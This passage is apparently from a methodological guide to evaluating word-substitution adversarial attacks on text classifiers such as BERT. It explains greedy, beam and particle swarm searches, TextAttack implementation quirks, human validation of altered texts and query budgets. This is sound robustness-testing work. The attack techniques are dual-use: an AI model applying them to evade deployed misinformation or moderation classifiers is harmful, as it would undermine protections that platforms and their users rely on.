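Results from recent checks vary just as widely. In *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025), human judges found that only 7% of the sampled texts preserved the meaning, 63% changed it and 30% were nonsense. The paper attributes the changes in meaning to substitutes from a masked language model and much of the nonsense to word deletion, so the result is not evidence against beam search itself. The sample was also hard, since every text came from a fact-checking dataset and 96% of them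 targeted an adversarially trained classifier.

Attacks that do more than swap single words have done better. For *Q-FAKER* (2025), which generates its texts, four people labelled the originals in one dataset with 84% accuracy and the altered texts with 82%. In *Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks* (2025), 244 participants found altered statements as realistic as the originals. Both studies also had people judge the originals, which gives a baseline for ordinary human error.

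Some evaluations still have no human check. *destroR* (2025), a benchmark for Bangla classifiers, relies on an automatic similarity threshold and acknowledges that the similarity model can score very short texts as more similar than they are.

Human raters need checking as well. In a trial run, Hauser and colleagues found that many raters accepted "good" and "bad" as interchangeable. They added a note that a replacement word had to preserve the meaning, not just fit the context, and they mixed in test pairs with obvious answers to catch careless raters.

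### The effect of stricter limits

Morris and colleagues used their ratings to set new limits for TextFooler. They raised the minimum word similarity from 0.5 to 0.9, required a sentence similarity of at least 0.98, measured with a different encoder, and added a grammar checker. On the MR film reviews, the average rating for preserved meaning rose from 3.37 to 4.18, while the attack success rate fell from 86.6% to 10.6%. The word-similarity limit had the largest effect, since removing it raised the success rate to 52.9%, while removing the grammar checker raised it only to 11.6%.

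BERT is still vulnerable to many valid attacks. Hauser and colleagues object that limits of 0.9 and 0.98 also exclude substitutions that raters accepted at lower similarities. With a word limit of 0.7 and a sentence limit of 0.85, they found that TextFooler still fooled BERT on 22.52% of AG News stories and 42.59% of Yelp reviews. Both teams obtained their figures with a greedy search, and a stronger search might have found more successful attacks.

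No threshold cleanly separates valid texts from invalid ones, and an attack will use whatever changes the limit allows. Hauser and colleagues found that all four attacks tended to choose words of low similarity. TextFooler also tended to insert rare words. On AG News, the words it removed occurred a median of 736 times in the training data, compared with 18 for the words it inserted. Evaluators should therefore report results under both a loose and a strict set of limits, with human ratings for each.

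### Why searches must share a search space

A poor search method can beat a good one if it searches a larger space, because the larger space contains more texts that fool the model. In Yoo and colleagues' benchmark, particle swarm search fooled the model on 96.6% of Yelp reviews with substitutes from HowNet, compared with 47.2% with word-vector substitutes.

Jin and colleagues reported a higher success rate for TextFooler than for the genetic attack, but the difference came from TextFooler's looser constraints. Morris and colleagues ran both searches on MR under the same constraints. With TextFooler's original constraints, the genetic search succeeded on 95.0% of reviews and TextFooler's greedy search on 91.1%. With the strict constraints, the figures were 12.0% and 10.6%. The genetic search did slightly better in both cases, but it needed over 40 times as many queries.

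Singh and colleagues' 2026 study of GAversary, a new genetic attack, has the same weakness. They compared it with BAE and A2T on MR, using a small neural network called WordCNN that classified 76.83% of the unaltered reviews correctly:

| Attack | After-attack accuracy | Words changed | Sentence similarity | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAversary | 5.82% | 21.37% | 0.83 | 91.72 |
| BAE | 27.58% | 12.85% | 0.85 | 59.25 |
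| A2T | 44.28% | 13.68% | 0.86 | 15.56 |

GAversary, which Singh and colleagues present as a better way to search, also differs from BAE in its substitutes and constraints. It takes substitutes from counter-fitted vectors, while BAE takes them from BERT. It has no part-of-speech or similarity constraints, while BAE has the strictest sentence-similarity limit of the four attacks Hauser and colleagues tested. A2T also uses counter-fitted vectors, but it has its own constraints and ranks words by the model's gradients. The 21.76-point gap between GAversary and BAE could therefore come from the genetic search, the substitutes, the missing constraints or some combination of these.

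GAversary's actual search space is also uncertain. The algorithm is supposed to leave common words such as "the" unchanged, but one published example changes "over the screen" to "over per screen".

An evaluator could measure how much GAversary's genetic search contributes by running it with BAE's substitutes and constraints, and then running BAE's search with GAversary's substitutes and constraints. These swaps are practical because Singh and colleagues built GAversary in TextAttack, which keeps these parts separate. The program must also apply each constraint in the same way throughout. For example, it must always compare an altered text with the original, or always with the previous version.

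### Differences in text quality between searches

Even within one search space, some searches find better texts than others. Yoo and colleagues measured this on BERT and Yelp with word-vector substitutes. Perplexity, in the last column, measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, so a smaller rise suggests more natural wording.

| Search | Words changed | Sentence similarity | Rise in perplexity |
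|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search, width 8 | 3.20% | 0.950 | 20.1% |
| Stepwise greedy search | 3.41% | 0.948 | 21.5% |
| Genetic search | 5.06% | 0.936 | 33.9% |
| Particle swarm search | 6.61% | 0.929 | 47.3% |
| Greedy search with word ranking (by deletion) | 6.85% | 0.928 | 47.2% |

These averages cover only reviews that every search broke. Otherwise, a search that also broke difficult reviews would look worse because those reviews needed more changes. However, the table doesn't show the quality of the altered texts for the difficult reviews, which often distinguish a strong search from a weak one.

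In a 100-word review, particle swarm search would change about seven words and beam search about three. If each substitution independently had a 90% chance of being acceptable, all three would be acceptable 73% of the time and all seven only 48% of the time. A search's lead in success rate can therefore shrink once people check the texts. The gap in the number of words changed is much smaller on SNLI, a collection of short sentence pairs, where particle swarm search changed 5.76% of words and beam search 5.59%.

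### Re-scoring after removing invalid texts

When a human check rejects an altered text, the evaluator should move that input from the broken group to the survivors. Dropping it from the test would be wrong, because the model classified the original correctly and the attack produced no valid counterexample. If people check only a random sample of the successful attacks, the corrected figures are

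valid breaks = B × (share of checked texts that are valid)

after-attack accuracy = (C − valid breaks) / N.

Suppose a model classifies 920 of 1,000 inputs correctly and an attack breaks 700 of them, which reduces accuracy to 22.0%. Raters check 200 of the 700 altered texts and accept 120, or 60%. An estimated 420 of the 700 breaks are therefore valid, so after-attack accuracy rises to 50.0% and attack success rate falls from 76.1% to 45.7%. Because raters checked only 200 texts, the corrected accuracy is uncertain by roughly four or five points either way.

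Each defence and each search needs its own sample, because the share of valid texts can differ between them. If the same attack breaks only 600 inputs under a second defence with the same clean accuracy, but raters accept 80% of those texts, the second defence has 480 valid breaks, compared with 420 for the first. It then ranks below the first defence, although it ranks above it when all breaks are counted.

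The corrected figures also need to use the same measure as the originals. Shen and colleagues re-scored several defences on the sentences they had checked, but switched from accuracy to the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Readers therefore can't tell from the two sets of results how much the invalid texts had affected the original scores.

Filtering out invalid texts after a search can miss valid attacks that a search under the stricter rule could find. An attack normally stops at its first success, so if raters reject that text, the input counts as a survivor, even though the attack might have found a valid text had it continued. Morris and colleagues give an example in which TextFooler fooled BERT by changing a film's "clever bits" to "clever smithereens". A rater would reject this, and filtering would count the review as a survivor. Under the stricter rule, the same search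 found "clever traits", which also flipped the label.

Filtering therefore tends to overstate robustness. It is better to build the stricter limits into the search and then have people check the texts it finds. If they reject one, the evaluator can exclude it and resume the search on the same input. The attack on that input counts as failed only if the search finds no acceptable text within the query budget.

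## Running greedy, beam and particle swarm search

Greedy, beam and particle swarm search all start with the original text and try to raise the same score. They stop when an altered text changes the predicted label or when they run out of moves. They differ mainly in how many altered texts they carry forward at once and whether they can undo a change.

To see how the searches differ, suppose a text has three replaceable words, a, b and c. Each has one permitted substitute, and a constraint allows at most two replacements. The label flips when the probability of the correct class falls below 0.50.

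| Words replaced | Probability of the correct class |
|---|---|
| none | 0.95 |
| a | 0.70 |
| b | 0.80 |
| c | 0.82 |
| a and b | 0.62 |
| a and c | 0.60 |
| b and c | 0.45 |

Here "bc" means the text with both b and c replaced, and likewise for the others. Replacing a weakens the model's prediction more than any other single replacement, but only bc, which leaves a unchanged, flips the label. Real texts can behave like this when either of two words is enough on its own to support the model's answer.

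The query counts below include one for the original text and one for each new text. A repeated text adds no queries because TextAttack caches the model's output for each text. Morris and colleagues report that this caching alone made one genetic search five times as fast.

### Greedy search with word ranking

This search decides once, at the start, which words matter most. It then works down the list.

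```
rank the words by importance
current = original text
for each word, most important first:
    try each permitted substitute for the word in current
    if any of these texts flips the label: stop (success)
    if the best of them has a higher score than current:
        current = that text
stop (failure)
```

Jin and colleagues rank by deletion. They remove one word at a time and measure how far the model's confidence falls:

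importance of a word = P(correct class, full text) − P(correct class, text without the word).

If removing a word changes the label, the word's score also includes the rise in the probability of the new label, which ranks such words higher. The shortened texts serve only to rank words. They are outside the search space, so if the classifier mislabels one, that does not count as a successful attack.

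A close alternative replaces each word in turn with an unknown-word token, the placeholder a model uses for words outside its vocabulary, so the text keeps its length. Both rankings take W queries for a text of W words.

PWWS ranks differently. Ren, Deng and colleagues, in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, base the order on both the word's saliency (its influence on the model's answer) and the change in classification probability. In the version that Yoo and colleagues tested, the formula is

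importance of a word = (change in score with the unknown-word token) × (largest rise in score from any substitute).

The second factor lowers the rank of a word that affects the model's prediction but has no damaging substitute. To compute this factor, the search must try every substitute for every word before it replaces anything.

With T substitutes per word, ranking the W words by deletion or by unknown token takes W queries, and the replacements take at most WT more. The total of W + WT is O(WT), so it grows in proportion to the length of the text. PWWS takes up to W + 2WT queries, which is also O(WT) but nearly twice as many.

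In the example, suppose that deleting a, b or c alone leaves the correct class at 0.60, 0.75 or 0.78, respectively. The importance scores are 0.35, 0.20 and 0.17, so the order is a, b, c. The search replaces a, which gives 0.70, and then b, which gives 0.62. It has used both replacements and fails after six queries: one for the original text, three for the ranking, and one each for a and ab.

PWWS fails in the same way. If the unknown-word token changes the score by the same 0.35, 0.20 and 0.17, the products are 0.0875, 0.030 and 0.022, so a again comes first. This run takes eight queries, because the search also tries b and c on their own during the ranking. Random order would do better here, because a comes last one time in three and the search then reaches bc.

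Implementations of this search differ in small ways that can change the result. TextFooler replaces a word only if doing so lowers the model's confidence, while the pseudocode in Yoo and colleagues' paper keeps the best substitute even if that raises the model's confidence. Read literally, the pseudocode also ends the search at the first word with no permitted substitute, whereas TextFooler moves on to the next word. When several substitutes flip the label, TextFooler picks the one that leaves the sentence most similar to the original. It also ranks every word before discarding function words such as "the", though discarding them first would save queries.

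A report should name the word-ranking method as well as the attack, because the ranking is easy to get wrong. By default, TextAttack ranks words by the effect of replacing each one with an unknown token. Its documentation describes this setting as a reimplementation of TextFooler's search, but Jin and colleagues rank words by the effect of deleting each one.

### Stepwise greedy search

Stepwise greedy search has no separate ranking. At each step it tries every permitted change anywhere in the text and keeps the best one.

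```
current = original text
repeat:
    try each permitted substitute for each unchanged word in current
    if there are none left to try: stop (failure)
    if any of these texts flips the label: stop (success)
    current = the text with the highest score
```

The search measures the effect of each remaining word again after every replacement, because a word that had little effect in the original text can have the largest effect after another word is replaced.

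That flexibility costs queries. The first step tries WT texts, the next (W − 1)T, and so on. If the search changes every word without success, the total is

T × (W + (W − 1) + ... + 1) = T × W(W + 1) / 2,

which is O(W²T). Doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the cost, where a ranked search would only double it. A cap on the number of replacements changes this considerably. With at most m replacements, the search takes m steps of up to WT queries each, so its cost again grows in proportion to length.

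PWWS made more queries than stepwise greedy search in eight of the 15 comparisons that Yoo and colleagues ran. This can happen when one or two replacements are enough to flip the label. The stepwise search then finishes after one or two rounds of about WT queries each, while PWWS needs about WT queries for its ranking alone.

In the example, the first step tries a, b and c and keeps a, at 0.70. The second step tries ab (0.62) and ac (0.60) and keeps ac. The search then stops, after six queries. It gets slightly closer to the threshold than the ranked search did, because it found that replacing c works better than replacing b once a has been replaced. But it cannot undo the replacement of a.

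### Beam search

Beam search keeps several texts at each step, so it has alternatives if the leading one does not lead to a successful attack. The number of texts it keeps is the beam width, b.

```
beam = {original text}
repeat:
    for each text in the beam:
        try each permitted substitute for each unchanged word
    if there are none left to try: stop (failure)
    if any of these texts flips the label: stop (success)
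    beam = the b new texts with the highest scores
```

Beam search with b = 1 is stepwise greedy search, and TextAttack implements greedy search that way. A wider beam repeats the same work for each text it holds, so the complexity is O(bW²T). The first step takes no more work than in greedy search, since the beam then holds only the original text.

With a width of 2, the first step in the example tries a, b and c and keeps a (0.70) and b (0.80). In the second step, a leads to ab and ac, while b leads to ab and bc. The search succeeds with bc (0.45) after seven queries, or eight if the program queries ab twice.

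Those seven queries cover the original and all six altered texts, so beam search checks everything in this small example. On a text of ordinary length it checks only a small share of the possible altered texts, and the size of that share depends on the beam width. Suppose the text had a fourth word, d, whose substitute gave 0.75. A beam of width 2 would keep a and d and never reach bc, while a beam of width 3 would also keep b and find bc.

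Beam search with width b finds a successful pair of changes only if at least one of them ranks among the best b single changes. It finds a larger set only if the changes can be made in some order that keeps every intermediate text among the best b at its step. Yoo and colleagues tested widths of 4 and 8, and TextAttack's default is 8.

### Beam search in ranked order

*BeamAttack* (Zhu, Zhao and Wu, 2023) combines beam search with word ranking. It ranks the words once, by replacing each in turn with a placeholder, and then goes through them one at a time, as a ranked greedy search does. At each word, it tries the substitutes in every text in the beam.

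Zhu and colleagues also change how the search chooses the next beam. Ordinary beam search selects only from the new texts, but they select the best texts from the previous beam and the new texts combined. In a ranked search, this allows some words to be left unchanged. Otherwise, every text would have to include a replacement for every word considered so far.

The search makes at most W queries for the ranking and bWT for the replacements, so this limit grows in proportion to the length of the text, even with a wide beam. Zhu and colleagues use a width of 10. On the MR film reviews, their attack averaged 650 queries per input, compared with 114 for TextFooler and 5,125 for particle swarm search. These figures do not isolate the effect of the search method, because the attack by Zhu and colleagues takes up to 50 substitutes per word from word vectors and another 50 from BERT, while the other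 two attacks use different sources.

In the example, this search needs a wider beam than ordinary beam search does. With the ranking a, b, c and a width of 2, the beam after the first word holds a and the original text. Replacing the second word adds ab and b. The best two of the four are ab (0.62) and a (0.70), so the text with only b replaced drops out. Replacing the third word can then produce only ac, because the constraint rules out replacing all three words, and the search fails after eight queries.

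With a width of 3, b stays in the beam, changing the third word turns it into bc, and the search succeeds after nine queries. Two searches with the same width can therefore explore quite different texts. An evaluator who reports "beam search, width 8" should also say whether the search takes the words in a fixed order and whether it ranks old texts alongside new ones.

### Particle swarm search

Russell Eberhart and James Kennedy published particle swarm optimisation in 1995. It moves a population of points, called particles, through a continuous space. Each particle has a position and a velocity. The velocity combines inertia, which keeps the particle moving in its current direction, with a pull towards the best position it has found and a pull towards the best position any particle in the swarm has found.

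Particle swarm search has to be adapted for text because a particle cannot move a fraction of the way from "perfect" to "spotless". Zang, Qi and colleagues (2019), in *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization*, make the movement probabilistic. A particle's position is a whole altered text, and its velocity is a list of numbers, one per word. Each number sets the probability that the particle will copy the corresponding word from one of the best texts.

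```
make p particles, each the original text with one random word replaced
give each word in each particle a random velocity
repeat for up to g rounds:
    record each particle's own best text and the swarm's best text
    if any particle's text flips the label: stop (success)
    for each particle:
        update the velocities
        with probability P_own: copy words from its own best text
        with probability P_swarm: copy words from the swarm's best text
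        with probability P_mut: replace one word at random
check the final texts, then stop
```

Write x(d) for the particle's word at position d, own(d) for the word there in its own best text, and swarm(d) for the word there in the swarm's best text. Zang and colleagues update the velocity v(d) by

v(d) ← ω × v(d) + (1 − ω) × [I(own(d), x(d)) + I(swarm(d), x(d))],

where ω is the inertia weight and I compares two words, giving +1 or −1. The inertia weight falls from round to round:

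ω = (ω_max − ω_min) × (g − t) / g + ω_min,

where t is the current round. High inertia early on keeps the particles moving independently, and low inertia later lets them gather around the best texts.

The two pulls also change over time. In each round, a particle moves towards its own best text with probability

P_own = P_max − (t / g) × (P_max − P_min)

and then towards the swarm's best text with probability

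P_swarm = P_min + (t / g) × (P_max − P_min).

Early rounds therefore favour the particle's own discoveries and later rounds favour the swarm's. When a particle moves, it copies each word separately, with probability

sigmoid(v(d)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−v(d))).

A copied word may be a substitute or the original word, so a pull can undo a replacement as well as add one.

Last comes mutation, which brings in words that neither best text contains. Its probability falls as the text moves away from the original:

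P_mut = max(0, 1 − k × (number of words changed) / W).

Zang and colleagues set k to 2, so mutation stops once half the words differ from the original.

#### A sign that differs between the paper and the code

The paper defines I as +1 when the two words agree and −1 when they differ. This works against the purpose of the pulls, because copying a word that already agrees changes nothing, and the rule makes copying less likely where both best texts differ from the particle. TextAttack's code uses the opposite sign, and the printed version is probably a mistake.

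If both best texts keep differing from the particle at some position, the velocity there approaches −2 under the printed rule and +2 under the reversed one. The chance of copying the better word is then 12% under the printed rule and 88% under the reversed one. Anyone who programs the search from the paper alone could therefore end up with a swarm that rarely copies words from its best texts.

#### The example with two particles

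A swarm of two particles can show how the seed matters. Suppose the seed places one particle at a and the other at c. The swarm's best text is then a, at 0.70. In the first of 20 rounds, Zang and colleagues' settings give P_own = 0.77 and P_swarm = 0.23.

The particle at c is already at its own best text, so the pull towards that text changes nothing. The pull towards the swarm's best text, a, could change two words, because the two texts differ at positions a and c. At both positions the particle agrees with its own best text and disagrees with the swarm's, so the two comparisons cancel, whichever sign the program uses. Averaged over random starting velocities, the particle copies each word with a probability of one half. It is equally likely to stay at c, add a to make ac, switch to a, or return to the original text, and none of these outcomes introduces b.

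Mutation can produce bc. With one of three words changed, the particle mutates with probability 1 − 2/3 = 1/3. If it picks either unchanged word with equal probability, half of its mutations replace b and so produce bc. Allowing for the pull, the particle has about a 14% chance of reaching bc in the first round, about a 27% chance of ending the round with word a replaced, and about a 59% chance of still holding only b or only c.

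If no word may change twice, the run can no longer succeed once both particles have replaced a, because the swarm will never try bc. Both particles' own best texts and the swarm's best text now include the replacement of a, so no pull can remove it. Mutation cannot change a back either.

A different seed might start the particles at b and c. The swarm's best text is then b, and a particle at c that copies the new b while keeping its own c reaches bc directly. The pull that led away from the solution in the first run helps the particle reach it here. A third seed might start both particles at a, and the search would then be certain to fail.

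With the usual 60 particles, about 40 would start at b or c in this example, and the chance that at least one reached bc in the first round would be 99.7%. Real texts are much harder to cover. A 150-word review with five substitutes per word has 750 possible single changes, and 60 particles can start at no more than 60 of them.

#### How TextAttack's version differs

Zang and colleagues describe mutation as a random replacement of one word. With that method, each particle would need about one or two queries per round, for a total on the order of g × p. TextAttack instead tries every substitute for every unchanged word, finds the best one at each position, and draws a position with a probability proportional to its gain in score. Each mutation can therefore take up to WT queries, hence the figure of O(gpWT). The developers describe this step as very slow in a code comment.

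Choosing by gain makes the swarm more effective per round but also more like a greedy search. In the example, a particle would start at a with a probability of 47%, at b with 28% and at c with 25%. A mutation from c would lead to bc 63% of the time and to ac 37%.

The mutation routine queries all the neighbouring texts but draws one without first checking whether any of them flips the label. A particle at c can therefore move to ac just after the model has mislabelled bc. An evaluator who logs every query can catch these cases and count the input as broken.

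TextAttack also checks the constraints after each pull, because copying words from another text can break a constraint even when both parent texts are valid. In the example, a particle at ab that copies c from ac would become abc, which has three replacements instead of the permitted two. The original program did not check for this. TextAttack redraws the set of copied words up to 20 times, and if every draw breaks a constraint, the particle stays where it was. Users can switch the check off, but the search could then leave the search space.

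A GitHub user pointed out that the code seems to pass the two texts to the movement routine in the wrong order. In the lines the user quoted, the routine starts from the best text and copies words from the particle, but its description calls for the reverse. A high copying probability would then preserve the particle's own words. This may not be a fault, but evaluators who rely on particle swarm search can check the order in their installed version.

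Other attacks reuse or modify this swarm. *Chain Association-based Attacking and Shielding Natural Language Processing Systems* (2024) keeps the same positions and velocities but takes its substitutes from chains of associated words. LEAP, a variant now included in TextAttack, gives each particle its own inertia weight and always mutates to the neighbour with the highest score. Under LEAP, a particle at c would mutate directly to bc, but every mutation of the unaltered text would lead to a.

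### Default settings and maximum cost

Zang and colleagues use 60 particles and up to 20 rounds, the same numbers as the earlier genetic attack, to keep the comparison fair. They tuned the other settings on validation data. The inertia weight and the movement probabilities each vary between 0.2 and 0.8. Starting velocities lie between −1 and 1, which give copying probabilities of 27% to 73%.

TextAttack's ready-made version of the attack keeps the 60 particles and 20 rounds and forbids changing a word twice. However, it sets the maximum velocity to 3, which gives copying probabilities of about 5% to 95%, and attributes that value to the paper. A description such as "particle swarm search with default settings" is therefore incomplete unless it names the program and version.

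The table gives the largest number of queries each search could make on a 20-word text with five substitutes per word, if it never succeeded and could change every word. Each count includes the query for the original text and counts repeated texts every time they occur.

| Search | Order of cost | Maximum queries |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy, ranked by deletion or unknown token | WT | 121 |
| Greedy, ranked by PWWS | WT | 221 |
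| Beam in ranked order, width 10 | bWT | 956 |
| Stepwise greedy | W²T | 1,051 |
| Beam, width 4 | bW²T | 3,901 |
| Beam, width 8 | bW²T | 7,701 |
| Particle swarm, 60 particles, 20 rounds | gpWT | about 120,000 |

Most runs use far fewer queries, since they stop at the first success and constraints usually limit the number of replacements. The swarm also mutates less often as its texts change. Even so, the table shows why an evaluator who switches search methods also needs to adjust the query budget.

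The number of substitutes per word affects every row. On SST-2, Zang and colleagues found an average of 11.0 substitutes per word in HowNet but only 3.1 in WordNet. Switching from WordNet to HowNet would by itself make the stepwise, beam and swarm searches use about three and a half times as many queries in the worst case. For greedy search with word ranking, the factor is nearer three, because it also makes one ranking query per word, however many substitutes the word has.

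### What each search misses

When an attack needs two replacements to succeed, greedy and beam search test only a small share of the possible texts. The same 20-word text has 4,750 altered versions with exactly two words changed. Ranked greedy search chooses a substitute for the top-ranked word and then tries five for the next, so it tests five of the 4,750, or 0.1%. Stepwise greedy search tests 95, or 2%. Beam search of width 8 tests at most 760, or 16%. At three replacements, its share falls to 0.5%, because the number of possible texts grows far faster than the number tested.

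Ranked greedy search has two limitations. It ranks words only once, by their importance in the original text, so it misses words that become important only after another change. It also makes a final choice for each word before moving to the next. An evaluator who suspects the ranking is poor can rerun the search with a different one with little extra work.

Stepwise greedy search corrects the ranking at each step but still follows a single path. It misses any combination whose first step looks second best, as bc does in the example. Beam search misses combinations that begin with several unimpressive steps. Repeating any of these searches on the same model gives the same result, unless the model itself is random, so extra computing power is useful only for widening the beam or running a different search.

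Particle swarm search can recover from a bad start because its pulls can restore an original word, and it can combine changes that two particles found separately. With HowNet substitutes on SST-2, it succeeded against BERT on 91.2% of the inputs in Zang and colleagues' tests, compared with 74.8% for the greedy search from PWWS. But once most particles resemble the same best text, the pulls can change little, and new words can enter only through mutation, which becomes rarer as the texts move away from the original. If the swarm has converged on a text that doesn't change the classifier's prediction, more rounds may not help, but a new seed gives the search a different starting point.

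## Setting the query budget

The query budget is the largest number of times an attack may call the victim model on one input. Some searches need a few dozen queries for a short text, while particle swarm search can need tens of thousands for a long one. A low budget may therefore stop the searches that need more queries too early to test them fairly.

### What extra queries gain

Yoo and colleagues measured how much more the searches that use more queries find when there is no query limit. They attacked BERT and an LSTM, an older kind of neural network that reads a text word by word, on 1,000 Yelp reviews and 500 MR reviews. They also attacked BERT on 1,000 SNLI sentence pairs. They ran each search separately with substitutes from word vectors, HowNet and WordNet, which makes 15 comparisons in all.

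The table gives the attack success rate against BERT with word-vector substitutes, followed by the mean number of queries per successful attack.

| Search | Yelp | MR | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, ranked by deletion | 33.7% (189) | 17.0% (29) | 18.5% (22) |
| Greedy, ranked by PWWS | 35.3% (259) | 21.0% (41) | 19.8% (26) |
| Stepwise greedy | 39.5% (810) | 20.6% (35) | 19.8% (7) |
| Beam, width 8 | 42.7% (5,546) | 21.8% (175) | 20.1% (18) |
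| Genetic | 37.6% (5,098) | 21.8% (516) | 20.0% (78) |
| Particle swarm | 47.2% (20,279) | 21.8% (2,413) | 20.1% (1,248) |

On Yelp, stepwise greedy search had a success rate 5.8 percentage points higher than ranking by deletion, but used about four times as many queries. Beam search gained another 3.2 points with nearly seven times as many queries as stepwise greedy search. Particle swarm search had the highest success rate, but it used over 100 times as many queries as the search with the fewest in the table. Genetic search had a lower success rate than stepwise greedy search and used six times as many queries. It beat beam search of width 8 in only one of the 15 comparisons.

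Yoo and colleagues report that, on average, particle swarm search made 6.3 times as many queries as beam search of width 8 and had a success rate 1.2 percentage points higher. The query ratio excludes one outlier, BERT on SNLI with word vectors, where particle swarm search used 1,248 queries and beam search used 18. Including it raises the ratio to 10.8.

These averages combine very different results for long and short texts. For BERT on Yelp, the swarm gained an average of 4.4 points across the three sources of substitutes, using roughly three times as many queries. In the nine comparisons on the shorter texts of MR and SNLI, it gained an average of 0.1 points.

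Yoo and colleagues suggest that attacking models like BERT may be approximately submodular, meaning that each substitution adds less when the text already contains others. If so, choosing the best single change at each step is a good strategy, and a wider search has few better combinations to find. But a search that uses few queries isn't necessarily adequate just because the texts are short. With HowNet substitutes on MR, stepwise greedy search broke 78.6% of reviews and beam search 81.2%, while ranking by deletion, which uses fewer queries, broke 53.6%, about a third fewer than beam search.

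### Success at different budgets

Yoo and colleagues plotted success rate against query budget, up to 20,000 queries per input on Yelp and 3,000 on MR and SNLI. On Yelp and MR, greedy search with word ranking has the highest success rate at small budgets, but stepwise greedy and beam search surpass it at larger ones. The genetic and particle swarm searches succeed less often.

At the smallest query budgets, replacing words in random order works better than ranking them by deletion, because it uses no queries on the ranking. At all larger budgets, ranking works better despite the queries it uses.

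Text length largely determines where the curves cross. Suppose each word has five permitted substitutes, an attack must change one word in 20, and the ranking puts the right words first. The approximate costs, including one query for the original text, are then:

| Length of text | Replacements | Ranked greedy | Stepwise greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 words | 1 | 26 queries | 101 queries |
| 200 words | 10 | 251 queries | 9,776 queries |

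With a budget of 1,000 queries, both searches could finish on the short text. On the long one, the ranked search would finish with queries left over, while the stepwise search would run out just before completing its first step. The benchmark shows the same effect. From MR to the much longer Yelp reviews, the mean number of queries rose about sixfold for ranking by deletion, 23-fold for stepwise greedy search and 32-fold for beam search.

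The number of permitted substitutes also matters, which helps to explain why SNLI is an exception. With word-vector substitutes, stepwise greedy search needed seven queries per success on SNLI, compared with 22 for ranking by deletion, and succeeded slightly more often. The strict constraints evidently left many words without any permitted substitute, so trying every substitution took fewer queries than ranking every word. With HowNet, which offers more substitutes, the ranked search again needed fewer queries than stepwise greedy search, 47 compared with 77.

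The population searches start slowly because they spread their early queries over many texts. In TextAttack's version of the swarm, one mutation of a 200-word text with five substitutes per word can take 1,000 queries, and there are 60 particles to mutate. The plots also end too early to show all of the swarm's successes on Yelp, where its successful attacks on BERT averaged more than 20,000 queries with every source of substitutes.

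Yoo and colleagues recommend beam search for inputs of a sentence or two. For longer inputs, they consider ranked greedy search the most practical choice, with beam and swarm search for anyone who wants the best result regardless of the number of queries. That advice suits someone who needs many adversarial texts quickly, for instance to train a model on them, but in a robustness test, finding an attack matters more than saving queries.

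### The argument over query caps

Li and colleagues took the opposite view of expensive searches in their benchmark of defences, also known as TextDefender. They capped the number of queries at

maximum substitutes per word × number of words in the text,

with 50 substitutes per word. An average AG News story has 44 words, which allows 2,200 queries, and an average IMDB review has 208, which allows 10,400.

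Li and colleagues capped the number of queries. They argue that searches that make massive numbers of queries are "especially unfair to defenders" because almost no model can stay accurate against them. They also wanted the attacks to be practical and the benchmark to finish in a reasonable time. In preliminary runs, genetic and particle swarm search were slow and did poorly under the cap, so the team tested the defences with TextFooler, TextBugger and BERT-Attack, which all use greedy search.

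The cap suits ranked greedy search well. The search tries at most 50 substitutes for each word, so the cap covers its worst case, apart from the queries used for ranking. In practice, the search rarely comes close to the cap. The highest average for any attack on any defence was 662 queries on AG News and 2,372 on IMDB.

Other searches do much worse under the same cap. If all 50 substitutes pass the constraints, stepwise greedy search has enough queries for only one replacement. One generation of the genetic search tries up to 50 substitutes in each of 60 texts. That takes up to 3,000 queries, more than the whole budget for an average news story. The genetic search's poor results under the cap are therefore weak evidence about what it could find with a larger budget.

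A more basic objection is that a capped test measures how many queries an attack needs and cannot establish that no adversarial texts exist. If a search would need 2,201 queries to find a permitted text that fools the model, a test capped at 2,200 counts that input as a survivor, even though the model still misclassifies the text. As long as the search respects the constraints, any drop in after-attack accuracy from a larger budget brings it closer to the true figure, so lifting the cap is not unfair to the defender in this sense.

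A large query budget does not guarantee that an attack will succeed. Even without a cap, particle swarm search succeeded on only 20.1% of SNLI inputs and 21.8% of MR reviews in Yoo and colleagues' narrowest search space. If a defence fails because the attacker may use bad synonyms, the remedy is to tighten the constraints. A query cap would leave those synonyms in the search space and give the attack fewer queries to find them.

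A query cap is useful when the evaluator wants to know how a classifier would hold up against attackers who can send it only a limited number of texts. A company may limit how many texts each account can submit, or watch for accounts that send many near-copies of the same text. The evaluator can set the budget from those limits, allowing for attackers with several accounts, and measure how much accuracy the classifier would keep. A cap also makes sense when comparing the efficiency of attacks or generating adversarial texts for training.

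Even with a realistic query cap, a test may underestimate an attacker who prepares on another model. Enhos, Wein and Alfeld (2025), in *Minimizing Queries, Maximizing Impact*, compiled a dictionary of damaging substitutions by attacking one sentiment classifier and then used it against a similar one. The attack succeeded on 97.7% of IMDB reviews with an average of 31 queries per review to the second classifier, so limiting queries to the deployed system would do little to stop it.

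A claim that a model is robust, or that one defence is more robust than another, needs the largest budget the evaluator can afford. Here is an invented example of two defences under the same search:

| Budget per input | After-attack accuracy, defence A | After-attack accuracy, defence B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 queries | 70% | 58% |
| 1,000 queries | 52% | 45% |
| 10,000 queries | 31% | 41% |
| 100,000 queries | 18% | 40% |

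With a cap of 1,000 queries, defence A looks better. Successful attacks on it take more queries, which may be useful, but with a larger budget the search can find adversarial texts for more of its inputs. Its accuracy is also still falling at the largest budget, so its true robust accuracy may be well below 18%.

### Drawing the curve and deciding when to stop

To plot success against budget, the evaluator records the number of queries at which each input first breaks. With N, C and B as before, let B(Q) be the number of initially correct inputs that break within Q queries. Then

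attack success rate at budget Q = B(Q) / C

after-attack accuracy at budget Q = (C − B(Q)) / N.

Inputs that never break stay in C at every budget, so one run at a high limit also gives the results for all lower limits. Budgets spaced by a roughly constant factor, such as 100, 300, 1,000 and 3,000, show both the quick successes and the slow ones.

Particle swarm search is an exception because its settings depend on the planned number of rounds. Raising the limit from 20 rounds to 40 changes how the particles behave from the second round onwards, so the longer search needs a fresh run. Changing the beam width also creates a different search.

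The evaluator then raises the budget until the curve flattens. A workable rule is to stop when two successive triplings of the budget each add less than one percentage point to the attack success rate. Li and colleagues used similar reasoning to choose the number of substitutes per word, though not the query cap. They settled on 50 substitutes because larger numbers hardly lowered accuracy further.

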